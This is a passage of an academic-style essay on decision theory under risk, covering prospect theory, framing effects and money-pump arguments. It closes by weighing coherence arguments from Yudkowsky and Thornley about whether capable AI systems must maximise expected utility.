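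He concluded that utility depends on how far people end up from their customary wealth. *The Birth of Portfolio Theory* (2024) describes this customary level as specific to each individual. It is usually the person's current wealth, but it may take time to adjust after a sudden gain or loss. His curve is convex for small gains and large losses, and concave for large gains and small losses. The curve shifts with customary wealth, so rich and poor people can both like small bets on long shots. But someone with this curve may rank the same two final fortunes differently depending on her customary wealth.

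### When saving can replace the gamble

In 1980 the economists Martin Bailey, Mancur Olson and Paul Wonnacott argued that Friedman and Savage's curve doesn't explain gambling, because a person with that curve can do at least as well by borrowing and saving.

Suppose Tom earns $30,000 a year for two years, can save or borrow without interest, and cares equally about both years. Spending $20,000 in a year is worth 0 to him, spending $30,000 is worth 3, and spending $40,000 is worth 10. He refuses to spend less than $20,000 in any year. If he spends all his income each year, the two years are worth 6 in total. If he bets $10,000 on a fair coin each year, they are worth 10 on average. But he can get 10 for certain by spending $20,000 in the first year and $40,000 in the second. Since a casino keeps part of what gamblers stake, saving is better than any bet it would offer him.

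Roger Hartley and Lisa Farrell replied in 2002 that saving often can't fully replace gambling. Suppose Tom earns only $25,000 a year. Over two years, his best plan without gambling is to spend $20,000 in one year and $30,000 in the other, which is worth 3. If he first bets $10,000 on a fair coin, he will have either $60,000 or $40,000 to spend, worth 10 or 0. The average is 5, so he should bet. If he had four years at the same income, he could spend $20,000 in three of them and $40,000 in the other, and the bet would no longer help.

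Hartley and Farrell showed that when the interest rate equals the rate at which a person discounts the future, saving removes the demand for gambles only at certain incomes. If borrowing costs more than saving earns, a person may have reason to keep gambling year after year.

Some goods are also of little use if one has them only every other year. A family that wants to move to a district with better schools gains little by living there in alternate years. It might still save for the move, as the traveller could save for her ticket when she had five days. But if saving would take until the children have grown up, a gamble may be the family's only chance.

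This dispute is about whether gambling is a good means to an end, so it affects coherence only in particular cases. If Tom knows that saving would get him the same thing on better terms and still prefers to bet, the shape of his utility curve can't be his reason for betting.

### Unlikely gains and likely losses

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky asked students and university staff in Israel to make imaginary choices. The amounts were in Israeli pounds, when the median family took home about 3,000 a month. Seventy-two people answered each question about unlikely outcomes in the table below, and 95 answered each question about likely ones.

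| Type of choice | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely gain | Gain 5 | 0.1% chance of gaining 5,000 | 72% |
| Likely gain | Gain 3,000 | 80% chance of gaining 4,000 | 20% |
| Unlikely loss | Lose 5 | 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 | 17% |
| Likely loss | Lose 3,000 | 80% chance of losing 4,000 | 92% |

Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern. Most people seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. A general liking for certainty can't explain the pattern, because in the last row almost everyone chose the gamble over a sure loss of 3,000, even though the gamble loses 3,200 on average.

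*What is Risk Aversion?* states that no utility function can produce this pattern under expected utility theory. The four majorities in the table don't prove that, because Markowitz's curve fits all four. Five pounds is a small gain or loss and 3,000 pounds is a large one, so the size of the stakes could explain the changes in attitude to risk.

The claim does hold if the pattern recurs at every size of prize. Suppose an agent would always rather have half of a prize for sure than an even chance of the whole prize. If u(0) = 0, then u(x/2) is greater than ½u(x) for every prize x. Applying this ten times gives

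u(x/1,024) > u(x)/1,024.

So she must also prefer a sure 1/1,024 of any prize to a one-in-1,024 chance of winning it all, and can't be risk-seeking about unlikely gains. The assumption about even chances is realistic. Kahneman and Tversky report that, over a wide range of wealth, most people value an even chance of winning 1,000 at between 300 and 400.

They explain the pattern mainly by how people weight probabilities. In their prospect theory, an agent multiplies the value of each gain or loss by a weight that depends on its probability. Suppose she values every pound equally, but gives a 0.1% chance a weight of 0.005 and an 80% chance a weight of 0.7. She then values the gamble on the unlikely gain at 25, so she prefers it to a sure gain of 5. She values the gamble on the likely gain at 2,800, so she prefers a sure gain of 3,000. The gambles on losses are worth −25 and −2,800 to her, so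 she prefers a sure loss of 5 to the first, but prefers the second to a sure loss of 3,000. These are the four popular choices. The extra weight on a 0.1% chance makes an unlikely prize more attractive and an unlikely loss more frightening, while the reduced weight on an 80% chance makes a likely prize less attractive and a likely loss less frightening.

Like the values of a risk function, these weights are not beliefs. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate them with a forced game of Russian roulette. Most people would pay much more to remove the only bullet than to reduce the number of bullets from four to three, though each change lowers the chance of death by one sixth. Prelec's *The Probability Weighting Function* summarises later estimates, in which the weight is typically higher than the probability for probabilities below about one third and lower than the probability for larger ones.

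Kahneman and Tversky also propose a value curve that is concave for gains and convex for losses, so each further pound gained or lost matters less than the one before. To test the curve separately from the weights, they offered people a choice between a 25% chance of 6,000 and a gamble with a 25% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 2,000. Every chance is 25%, so the weights cancel, and the choice depends on whether the value of 6,000 is greater than the value of 4,000 plus the value of 2,000. For gains, 82% chose the gamble with two smaller prizes. When the amounts were losses, 70% chose to risk the single loss of 6,000.

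The value curve is convex for losses, which makes people more willing to gamble, and concave for gains, which makes them less willing to buy lottery tickets. Extra weight on an unlikely prize must be large enough to offset this second effect. An agent offered a chance p of winning x is risk-seeking only if the weight it gives p exceeds v(px)/v(x), where v is the value curve.

### Whether the fourfold pattern is coherent

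An agent can have the pattern in the table without treating gains and losses differently, by applying a single risk function of the kind Buchak defends to her total wealth. Suppose she values each pound equally and her risk function turns probabilities of 0.1%, 20%, 80% and 99.9% into weights of 0.005, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.995. In the last row of the table, she has a 20% chance of avoiding the loss of 4,000, so she values the gamble at −4,000 + 0.3 × 4,000 = −2,800 and prefers it to losing 3,000. The same method gives the other three popular choices.

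If the function always rises, she passes the dominance test, and she can say that she wants both some chance of a fortune and safety from disaster. If Buchak is right that agents may decide for themselves how to weight chances, this pattern is as coherent as consistent caution. An agent who desires the chances themselves, as Victor does, could have it too. *What is Risk Aversion?* argues that one set of desires about chances can yield both the fourfold pattern and a preference for known chances over unknown ones.

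The 1979 version of prospect theory is harder to defend as a guide to choice, because it weights each outcome's probability separately and so can favour dominated options. Kahneman and Tversky assume that people notice and discard such options before evaluating the rest. Even then, an agent may prefer A to B and B to C, although C dominates A. They call such consequences "normatively unacceptable" and say that people normally correct them once they notice them. For gains, the later version by Tversky and Kahneman (1992) matches Quiggin's theory, which avoids the problem.

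The weights may also reflect trouble with numbers. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that people find very small probabilities hard to grasp, and so either ignore or exaggerate them. Suppose someone would pay 20 pounds for a one-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 pounds, but only 5 pounds after seeing the thousand tickets spread out on a table. If seeing the tickets only helped her grasp how small the chance was, her higher price didn't reflect a settled view about how much small chances should count.

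Later studies generally support the pattern as a description of groups. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues published a test of the original questions on 4,098 people in 19 countries. They converted the amounts to current local money and had each person answer every question. The original result held for 94% of the questions, although some effects were weaker. Lauzier and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies and a 2025 study of 109,658 people in China as evidence that risk-seeking is the more common attitude toward losses.

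### The same money as a gain and as a loss

A different pair of questions from 1979 makes the mixed pattern much harder to defend as coherent. Kahneman and Tversky asked 70 people to imagine they had been given 1,000 pounds and could then choose between another 500 for sure and an even chance of another 1,000. Of these, 84% chose the sure 500. They asked 68 others to imagine they had been given 2,000 pounds and had to choose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. This time 69% chose the gamble.

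In both questions, the sure option leaves a person 1,500 pounds richer than before, and the gamble leaves her either 1,000 or 2,000 richer. A convex utility curve, a threshold, a risk function or a desire for chances could justify taking the gamble, but only in both questions, because these defences depend on total wealth and its chances. Pleasure in gambling can't justify choosing differently either, since both questions offer the same coin flip. Anyone who wants money only for what it will buy fails the test of description if she makes both popular choices.

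Nobody answered both questions, so the result doesn't directly show that anyone would choose the sure option when it was a gain and the gamble when it was a loss. But if the two groups were alike, at least 53% of people would have done so. The effect is probably smaller in some other groups. In a repeat of a similar 1986 problem, reported in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, 84% avoided risk for gains and 56% avoided it for losses. On the same assumption, at least 28% would have switched.

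Describing the chances differently can also change the choice. When Kahneman and Tversky offered a 20% chance of 4,000 or a 25% chance of 3,000, 65% of participants chose the larger prize. They then described a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. Before the game began, participants had to choose whether they would receive 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000 if they got through. The overall chances were still 20% for the 4,000 and 25% for the 3,000, but 78% now chose the 3,000. Participants seem to have ignored the first stage because it was the same for both options.

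Judging gains and losses separately can even lead people to choose a dominated combination. In a problem that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1981, people faced two decisions together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen by 73% of people. Together, these options give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When the researchers showed another group the combined totals, everyone chose the better combination.

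### When a loss matters in itself

A defender of the switch can reply that losing 500 pounds and gaining 500 pounds are different experiences, even if they lead to the same bank balance. Kahneman and Tversky compare money to temperature, where the same object can feel hot or cold depending on the temperature a hand has adapted to. They call the level from which people measure gains and losses the reference point. If people care about changes as well as totals, the two questions may not have offered the same outcomes.

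The idea that losses hurt more than equal gains please is not enough to support the reply. If every pound lost counts double, the sure loss of £500 counts as 1,000. An even chance of losing £1,000 also counts as 1,000 on average, so the doubling gives no reason to gamble.

But suppose any loss, whatever its size, brings a disappointment as bad as losing another 100 pounds, and any gain brings a satisfaction worth another 100. The sure loss is then as bad as losing 600 pounds, while the gamble on losses is as bad, on average, as losing ½ × 1,100 = 550. The sure gain is worth 600 and the gamble on gains is worth 550. An agent with these feelings should make both popular choices, and each serves what she cares about.

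This is a redescription, so it needs the same kind of evidence as the climber's love of long odds. One test is whether she would rather get 1,000 pounds and then another 400 than get 2,000 and then lose 500. If her feelings about gains and losses are as strong as the example assumes, she should prefer the first, because she would give up 100 pounds to have a satisfaction instead of a disappointment. If she finds that trade absurd, those feelings can't explain her choices.

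Another test is to tell her that the two questions lead to the same final amounts. If she has a real concern about losing, she can agree and still want to answer them differently, but if the wording misled her, she will want to change one of her answers. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that stating a choice in terms of total wealth is perhaps the most effective way to remove risk-seeking about losses. If they are right, many people who gamble to avoid a loss don't value avoiding it enough to keep preferring the gamble once they think about totals. But the new wording can also mislead people by hiding something they care about, so the test should rely on the choice they endorse after seeing both versions.

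One can also keep the wording the same and change what has happened. Losing 500 pounds may spoil an agent's plans if she has owned the 2,000 for a month and planned a holiday with it, but not if someone mentions the 2,000 only a moment before taking part of it back. An agent who cares about real losses should respond to this difference more than to the words "gain" and "lose".

The effect of wording is clearest when people's histories are the same. In another problem from 1981, Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. When one programme would save 200 people and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and otherwise none, 72% chose the sure programme. When the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first and a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would under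 the second, only 22% chose the sure one.

The same number of people live and die in both versions, and nobody has gained or lost anything beforehand. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, in which case the sure programme is better in the first version. But if she understands that exactly 200 will live in both, she can't justify the switch by a special concern about deaths, because the sure programme results in 400 deaths in each version.

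Gamblers who chase their losses are a harder case. Kahneman and Tversky describe a man who has lost 2,000 in a business venture and can now choose between a sure gain of 1,000 and a 50% chance of gaining 2,000. If he still measures from where he started, he sees a choice between a sure loss of 1,000 and a 50% chance of breaking even, and he is more likely to gamble. They cite a similar finding that people at the racetrack bet more on long shots as the day goes on.

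Breaking even may matter to him, for instance if he borrowed the 2,000 and will lose his shop unless he repays it all tonight. Then he has a threshold, and he should want the gamble even if he thinks only about totals. If breaking even affects only how today's account closes, he could ask whether he would still gamble if the loss had come yesterday. If he would then take the 1,000, the date of the loss matters to him only because of where he started counting, and he has no reason of his own to risk the money tonight.

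## What sequences of choices reveal

The man who measures gains and losses from yesterday's balance may take a gamble that he would turn down if he measured from today's. If he switches between the two, he may pay to make a trade and later pay again to undo it. A money pump is a series of such trades in which the agent accepts every one and is certain to end up worse off. This is a loss by the agent's own values, because it would rather have made no trades.

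### Paying to go round in a circle

The simplest money pump works on circular preferences. The gambler described earlier prefers gamble A (an even chance of $40 or $60) to gamble B (an even chance of $0 or $90), B to a sure $55, and the $55 to A. If she holds the $55, she will pay a cent to swap it for B, another cent to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for the $55. She then has the $55 again but has lost three cents.

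This pump fails if she looks ahead. *Risk*, a chapter of course notes on decision theory, explains how she could escape by backward induction, which means working out her last choice first. She knows she would accept the third trade, so the second trade would lead her to the $55, not to A. Since she prefers B to the $55, she stops at B, having paid one cent for something she wanted.

But the notes also describe a pump that works on someone who knows every offer in advance. Suppose the gambler starts with A and faces three choices:

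1. She can pay a cent to keep A for good, or go on for free.
2. If she goes on, she can swap A for B and stop, or go on again.
3. If she goes on again, she can keep A or swap it for the $55.

At the last step she would take the $55, so at the second step she is choosing between B and the $55, and she would take B. At the first step she is therefore choosing between A minus a cent and B, and she pays the cent. She could have kept A for free by going on twice and then refusing the swap, but she correctly predicts that she would accept it.

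### How the second traveller changes his mind

The second traveller's risk function, r(p) = √p, puts all gambles in a single order, so his preferences contain no such circle. He also never prefers a gamble to one that dominates it.

No one can exploit him just by selling him several bets, either. He values a $100 bet on heads at $70.71 and a $100 bet on tails at the same amount, but he would not pay $70 for each and lose $40 for certain. Once he has bought the bet on heads for $70, buying the other would replace an even chance of gaining $30 or losing $70 with a sure loss of $40, so he would refuse. Briggs (2014), in *Lecture 5*, dismisses a similar argument against cautious agents for the same reason. Under Buchak's theory, the value of two bets together need not equal the sum of their separate values.

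A money pump can exploit him only if it involves choices at different times. Suppose he gets $100 if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, he chooses between a sure $50 and a 26% chance of $100. He can plan his choice before the toss and reconsider it after tails.

| When he compares them | With the sure $50 | With the 26% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | $85.36 | $79.37 |
| After tails | $50 | $50.99 |

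Before the toss, the plan with the sure $50 guarantees him $50 and gives him an even chance of another $50, so he values it at 50 + √0.5 × 50. The plan with the gamble gives him a 63% chance of $100, which he values at √0.63 × 100. He therefore prefers the plan with the sure $50 by almost $6, but after tails he prefers the gamble by 99 cents.

His risk function explains the change, because it gives the most weight to the first few percentage points of a chance. Before the toss, he already has a 50% chance of $100 from heads. The gamble raises that chance to 63%, an increase he weights at 0.087. After tails, his chance of $100 is zero without the gamble and 26% with it, an increase he weights at 0.51. In both cases he must give up a guarantee of at least $50, and the better chance of $100 makes up for that only after tails.

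An agent that satisfies the independence axiom can't change its mind like this. The two plans differ only in what happens after tails, so its ranking of the plans must match its ranking of the sure $50 and the gamble.

Now suppose the traveller starts with the plan that includes the gamble. Before the toss he pays $1 to switch to the sure $50. If the coin lands heads, he ends up with $99 instead of $100. If it lands tails, he pays another 50 cents to switch back to the gamble. He then has the same 26% chance he started with, but has spent $1.50. He ends up with less money than if he had kept his original plan, however the coin and the gamble turn out.

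Briggs uses the Allais choices to build the same kind of money pumps against a risk-averse agent with r(p) = p². Violating the independence axiom makes an agent vulnerable to these pumps, whether it avoids or seeks risk.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

The traveller is certain to lose money only if he fails to plan for his own change of mind. Decision theorists distinguish three ways he might handle that change. A naive chooser starts on whatever plan looks best now and never asks whether he will carry it out. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will prefer later and rules out any plan he would abandon. A resolute chooser, as in the case of the hundred bets, keeps to the plan he judged best at the start.

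| Way of choosing | Heads | Tails, and the gamble would win | Tails, and the gamble would lose | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $99 | $98.50 | −$1.50 | $78.23 |
| Sophisticated | $100 | $100 | $0 | $79.37 |
| Resolute | $99 | $49 | $49 | $84.36 |

The naive traveller makes both trades. The sophisticated traveller sees that he would switch back after tails, so he doesn't pay for the first switch. The resolute traveller pays $1 for the sure $50 and keeps it.

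Nobody recommends naive choice, so the dispute is about the other two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates sophisticated choice with Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and then sail home to Ithaca. He would most like to sail past untied, but he knows the sirens' song would make him abandon that plan and stay on their island. So he accepts some humiliation and has his crew tie him to the mast.

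The sophisticated traveller also pays to restrict his later choices. Suppose he will be free to choose between the $50 and the gamble after tails, and before the toss someone offers to remove the gamble for $5. If he refuses, he expects to take the gamble after tails, so his prospects are worth $79.37 to him. If he pays, he gets $95 on heads and $45 on tails, which he values at $80.36. He therefore accepts the offer. But if he had kept his money and taken the $50 after tails, he would have been $5 better off however the coin landed.

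In *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, Briggs (2015) argues that agents who violate this principle can end up with dominated strategies of this sort. Buchak had claimed that either sophisticated or resolute choice could defend her agents' behaviour over time, and Briggs denies this for sophisticated choice. A defender can say that the better strategy was never really available, since the traveller knew he wouldn't follow it. That is a good defence of his decision to pay, given what he expected to do, but a weaker defence of his preferences, because they alone kept him from getting the extra $5. Unlike Ulysses, whose desires are changed by the sirens, the traveller wants the same thing after tails as before, and he always knew that the coin might land tails.

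The economist Peter Hammond used this problem to argue for expected utility theory. He assumes that an agent's later choices depend only on what can still happen, and that a rational agent is willing to carry out the plan it judges best at the start. Suppose such an agent prefers the 26% gamble to a sure $50, and will face that choice if a coin lands tails. After tails, it will take the gamble, since heads is no longer possible. Before the toss, it must therefore also prefer the plan that includes the gamble, or it would fail to carry out the plan it judged best. The same reasoning applies to any other pair of options and any other prize on heads, which gives the independence axiom.

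Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen deny that later choices should depend only on what can still happen. In Machina's example, a parent would rather toss a coin for a treat than choose which child gets it. If the coin lands in her daughter's favour and she considers only what can still happen, she should want to toss it again, because she still prefers a toss to handing her daughter the treat. But she has no reason to toss again, since her son has already had his chance.

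It is less clear that the second traveller can say this. The son's past chance still matters to the parent because she cares about fairness. The traveller wants only money, and once the coin has landed tails, the $100 he would have won on heads adds nothing to what he gets. He can say, as Buchak would, that he chose his plan for the way all its possible outcomes fit together, including the one on heads. This explains why he made the plan, but he still needs a reason to keep to it when he would now rather have the gamble.

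The encyclopedia questions whether an agent can choose against its own preferences, if a preference is a judgment about which option is better all things considered. If the traveller cares about keeping his commitments, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and he no longer wants only money. Perhaps defenders of resolute choice mean that he has already made the decision, so he has no real choice if the coin lands tails. But people sometimes stick to a plan while wishing they could depart from it, and the traveller has a reason to be someone who sticks to his plans, because he then gets the plan he values at $85.36 without paying a fee to remove the gamble.

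But resoluteness changes how his taste for risk affects his choices. After tails, he takes a sure $50 over a gamble he would accept if someone offered it on its own. If he sticks to the best plan for a long series of small bets, the long-run argument applies, and he will mostly choose as a risk-neutral agent would.

### Valuing one stage at a time

The traveller might try to avoid the conflict by working backwards through each plan instead of valuing it as a whole. He would replace the later choice with the sure amount he finds equally good, then value the first stage. Decision theorists call this folding back. After tails he values the gamble at $50.99, so before the toss he faces an even chance of $50.99 or $100, which he values at $85.65. He now prefers the plan with the gamble to the plan with the sure $50, which he values at $85.36, and he has no reason to switch at any point.

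But a 63% chance of $100 is now worth $85.65 to him when it comes in two stages and $79.37 when it comes in one. With more stages, the difference becomes absurdly large. Suppose he values a 1% chance of $100 at $10 in a single draw. A hundred successive draws, each with about a one-in-10,000 chance of the same prize, still give him a 1% chance overall, but folding back from the last draw, he values the series at about $63. For someone who wants only money, this clearly fails the description test.

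*Dynamic Choice and Nonexpected Utility* (1998) gives a more general result by combining folding back with sequential consistency, the condition that an agent uses the same family of decision theories throughout. Agents with rank-dependent theories like Quiggin's can meet both conditions only if they depart from expected utility theory in at most one stage.

If the traveller values plans as wholes instead, swapping equally good options within a plan can change its value. After tails, he is indifferent between the sure $50 and a 25% chance of $100, but replacing the first with the second lowers the value of his plan from $85.36 to $79.06. For an expected utility maximiser who was indifferent between the two, the swap would not change the value of any larger plan. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld proposed a test of consistency over time based on later choices between equally good options, and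 theories that give up only the independence axiom fail it.

Briggs objects that agents like this can't simplify a decision by working out what each part is worth. Buchak accepts that they find ordinary decisions harder, but argues that they still have natural ways to simplify those decisions. She also points out that the difficulty is a practical drawback and does not by itself show that only expected utility maximisers are rational.

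### Refusing free information

An agent that can't trust its later choices may also prefer not to learn something. Suppose the coin has already landed under a cup, and the traveller must say what he will take if it shows tails. If he decides now, he picks the sure $50, and his plan is worth $85.36 to him. Now suppose someone offers to lift the cup before he decides, for free. If he sees tails, he will take the gamble. Looking therefore gives him the plan he values at $79.37, and a sophisticated traveller would pay up to $5.98 to keep the cup where it is.

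Expected utility maximisers never have to do this. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't lower their expected utility, and that it raises it whenever the evidence might lead them to a better choice. Let e stand for what the agent might learn and A for the options. Then

max over A of Σ P(e) × EU(A given e) ≤ Σ P(e) × [max over A of EU(A given e)].

On the left, the agent picks one option for every case. On the right, it picks the best option for each case separately, which can't do worse. The proof assumes that looking doesn't reduce the payoffs and that the agent will use the evidence rationally. It also assumes that an option's value now is the average of its values after each possible discovery, which isn't true for the traveller. If he learns heads, the plan with the sure $50 is worth $100, and if he learns tails, it is worth $50. The average is $75, but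 he values the plan at $85.36.

*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) gives an Allais example for a cautious agent with linear utility and r(p) = p². She can have $1,000 for sure, or draw one of 100 tickets, of which one pays nothing, ten pay $2,000 and 89 pay $1,000. She values the draw at $990.10, so she takes the sure money. If she found out that the ticket was one of the 11 that pay either nothing or $2,000, she would switch to the draw, because she would then have a ten-in-11 chance of $2,000. If she found out that it was one of the other 89, she would get $1,000 either way. Finding out which group the ticket is in would therefore give her the same prospects as choosing the draw, so she would rather not know.

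They also report Peter Wakker's more general 1988 result that, under sophisticated choice, any theory that allows violations of the sure-thing principle sometimes leads agents to refuse free information. This applies to risk-inclined agents as well as cautious ones. Resolute choice avoids the problem, though rather trivially, since a resolute agent can look at the information and then do what it had already planned.

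In the coin example, the traveller refuses to look because the news would make him gamble. In other cases, he refuses because the news would make him play safe. As described earlier, he would give up a guaranteed $1 million for a 10% chance of $1.03 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But if he learned that his ticket was among the 11 tickets on which the options differ, he would take the guaranteed million. He should therefore pay up to about $4,500 not to find out.

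Buchak defends such refusals by noting that even true evidence can lead an agent to do something that turns out worse. If the traveller sees tails and takes the gamble, for example, he has a 74% chance of ending up with nothing when he could have had $50. For an expected utility maximiser, the chance that the evidence will help always makes up for this risk.

She has also suggested that refusing evidence might be reasonable in practice but wrong for someone who only wants true beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that a cautious agent can't rely on this distinction. Suppose the agent is 65% confident of some claim, and could look at evidence that is equally likely to raise her confidence to 70% or lower it to 60%. They measure accuracy by how close her confidence is to the truth, using a score under which someone with her risk function always expects her current confidence to do best.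 With one such score for r(p) = p², where a perfect result is 0, she assigns a value of −0.455 to not looking and −0.470 to looking. Looking gets the lower value because the evidence might push her away from the truth, and she gives that possibility extra weight.

Their theorem doesn't cover risk-inclined agents, and in this example the second traveller would look. One score that meets the same conditions for √p penalises him by (1 − √x)² if the claim is true and by x if it is false, where x is his confidence, which is above one half. Looking is then worth −0.151 to him and not looking −0.156, because he gives more weight to the chance that the evidence brings him closer to the truth. So he may keep the cup over the coin because of what he would do with the news, and still welcome evidence when he only wants to know whether something is true.

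### Why convex utility is safe from the pump

The first section's agent, who maximises expected utility with the convex curve u(x) = (x/100)², values the gamble after tails at $50.99, just as the second traveller does. For him, the 26% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.26, while the sure $50 has a utility of 0.25.

Before the toss, the plan with the gamble has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.26 = 0.63, and the plan with the sure $50 has ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.625. He prefers the gamble both times, so he won't pay to switch away from it, doesn't want a device that removes it, and doesn't mind looking under the cup.

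No other series of foreseeable trades can pump him either. Any trade he accepts raises his expected utility at that point, so it also raises the expected utility of his whole plan by the gain multiplied by the chance of reaching that point. A series of trades that left him worse off in every case would lower the expected utility of his plan, so he would have refused at least one of them.

This protection requires him to have one curve for his final total. If he started counting from zero again after each trade, his choices could depend on what he counted as a gain or a loss, as many people's do, and someone could get him to trade back and forth.

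Other people can still profit from his taste for risk. He would pay a casino $70 for the coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, and the casino would gain $20 on average. But he knowingly accepts that average loss for an even chance of coming out $30 ahead. A critic who objects to this exchange needs an argument other than a money pump.

### Whether capable agents must maximise expected utility

Some writers on AI use money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They reason that a capable system won't accept sure losses, that only expected utility maximisers can reliably avoid them, and that capable systems will therefore act as expected utility maximisers.

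Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, defends the link between avoiding sure losses and maximising expected utility in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one example, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with one orange, as before, but only five apples. Her trades don't fit any consistent rate of exchange between apples and oranges. Yudkowsky argues that an agent whose trades fit no consistent rates could always have rearranged them to get more of something it wants and no less of anything else. He concludes that an agent that wastes nothing must act as though it gave each good a fixed relative value, which he calls a utility.

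He argues that similar reasoning leads agents to multiply utilities by probabilities when outcomes are uncertain. He admits that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he thinks a powerful AI system may make no mistakes that people can notice, in which case it would look coherent to them.

The fruit example involves no risk, and the second traveller would easily pass it. Ruling him out requires the independence axiom, and the money pump for that axiom works only against naive choosers.

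The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects more broadly that no theorem proves the claim this argument relies on. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about their four axioms nor Savage's theorem is about sure losses. Philosophers have offered money pumps in support of each axiom, most fully in a 2022 book by Johan Gustafsson, but these arguments rely on further assumptions about how agents choose over time. Thornley concentrates on the completeness axiom because Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms also assume it.

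Completeness rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If she still has no preference with the dollar added, she has a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent her preferences.

An agent with a gap in her preferences seems vulnerable to a money pump. She might swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the same egg with a scratch on it, although she prefers the egg without the scratch. Thornley replies that she can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She then keeps the album at the second trade, which doesn't go against her preferences because she has none between the album and the scratched egg. He argues that this holds generally, as long as her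 strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she can reason backward from the last one.

The second traveller can't use this defence, because his preferences have no gaps and he strictly prefers the gamble after tails. A policy of keeping the sure $50 would stop the money pump, but he would have to act against his preference to follow it.

One answer to Thornley is that the policy gradually fills the gaps in the agent's preferences. Once the agent has given up the egg for the album, it turns down the scratched egg, just as it would if it preferred the album. After many trades, an observer might not be able to tell it from an agent with complete preferences. But its eventual ranking depends on which offers came first, so nobody could have predicted its choices from a utility function it had at the start.

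A stronger answer is that an agent with gaps in its preferences may miss gains that it wants. Suppose a curator values paintings and manuscripts but has no rate of exchange between them. If a coin lands heads, she can give up one manuscript for three paintings, and if it lands tails, she can give up one painting for three manuscripts. She has no preference about either swap, so she might refuse both. But accepting whichever swap comes up would gain her one painting and one manuscript on average. If she judges plans by the average number of each, she should prefer to accept, as she would if she valued a painting and a manuscript equally.

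This gives her a good reason to adopt a rate of exchange, but refusing both swaps is not a sure loss, because if the coin lands heads she keeps a manuscript she would otherwise have given up. The argument also assumes that she should judge plans by averages, which Buchak denies.

Complete preferences would not be enough to make an agent an expected utility maximiser either. Consider an AI system that wants only money, has the second traveller's risk function, chooses the best overall plan at the start and then follows it. This risk function always scores a dominated plan lower than the plan that dominates it, so the system never carries out a dominated plan if it can foresee its options. Yet no utility function for money fits all its choices, because it would take the 26% gamble over $50 if that were its only choice, but would plan to take the $50 if the choice came after a coin toss that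 might have paid $100.

A defender of the coherence argument could turn to the complete class theorem, which does concern dominated strategies. Under this theorem, roughly, a plan is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. But those probabilities need not match the agent's beliefs. The imagined system would choose a flip that pays $100 on heads over a sure $60, as though heads had at least a 60% chance. It would make the same choice if the flip paid on tails instead. Someone who inferred its beliefs from the first choice would wrongly expect it to take the $60 in the second case.

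Even a system that maximised expected utility might have a convex utility curve. It could then stake most of its money on a gamble with a lower average payoff, and no money pump would show that it had made a mistake.
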